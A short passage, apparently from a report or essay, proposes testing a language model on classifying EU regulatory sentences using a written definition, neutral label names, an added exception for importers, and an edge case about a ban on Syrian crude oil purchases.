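An office could test a current model in the same way by giving it the EU definition of a regulatory sentence and calling the two classes LABEL_1 and LABEL_2. It could then add an exception, such as that the definition does not apply to importers, and test sentences about importers and operators with and without the exception. The sentence banning the purchase of Syrian crude oil, which the written definition excludes, would also be a good test.
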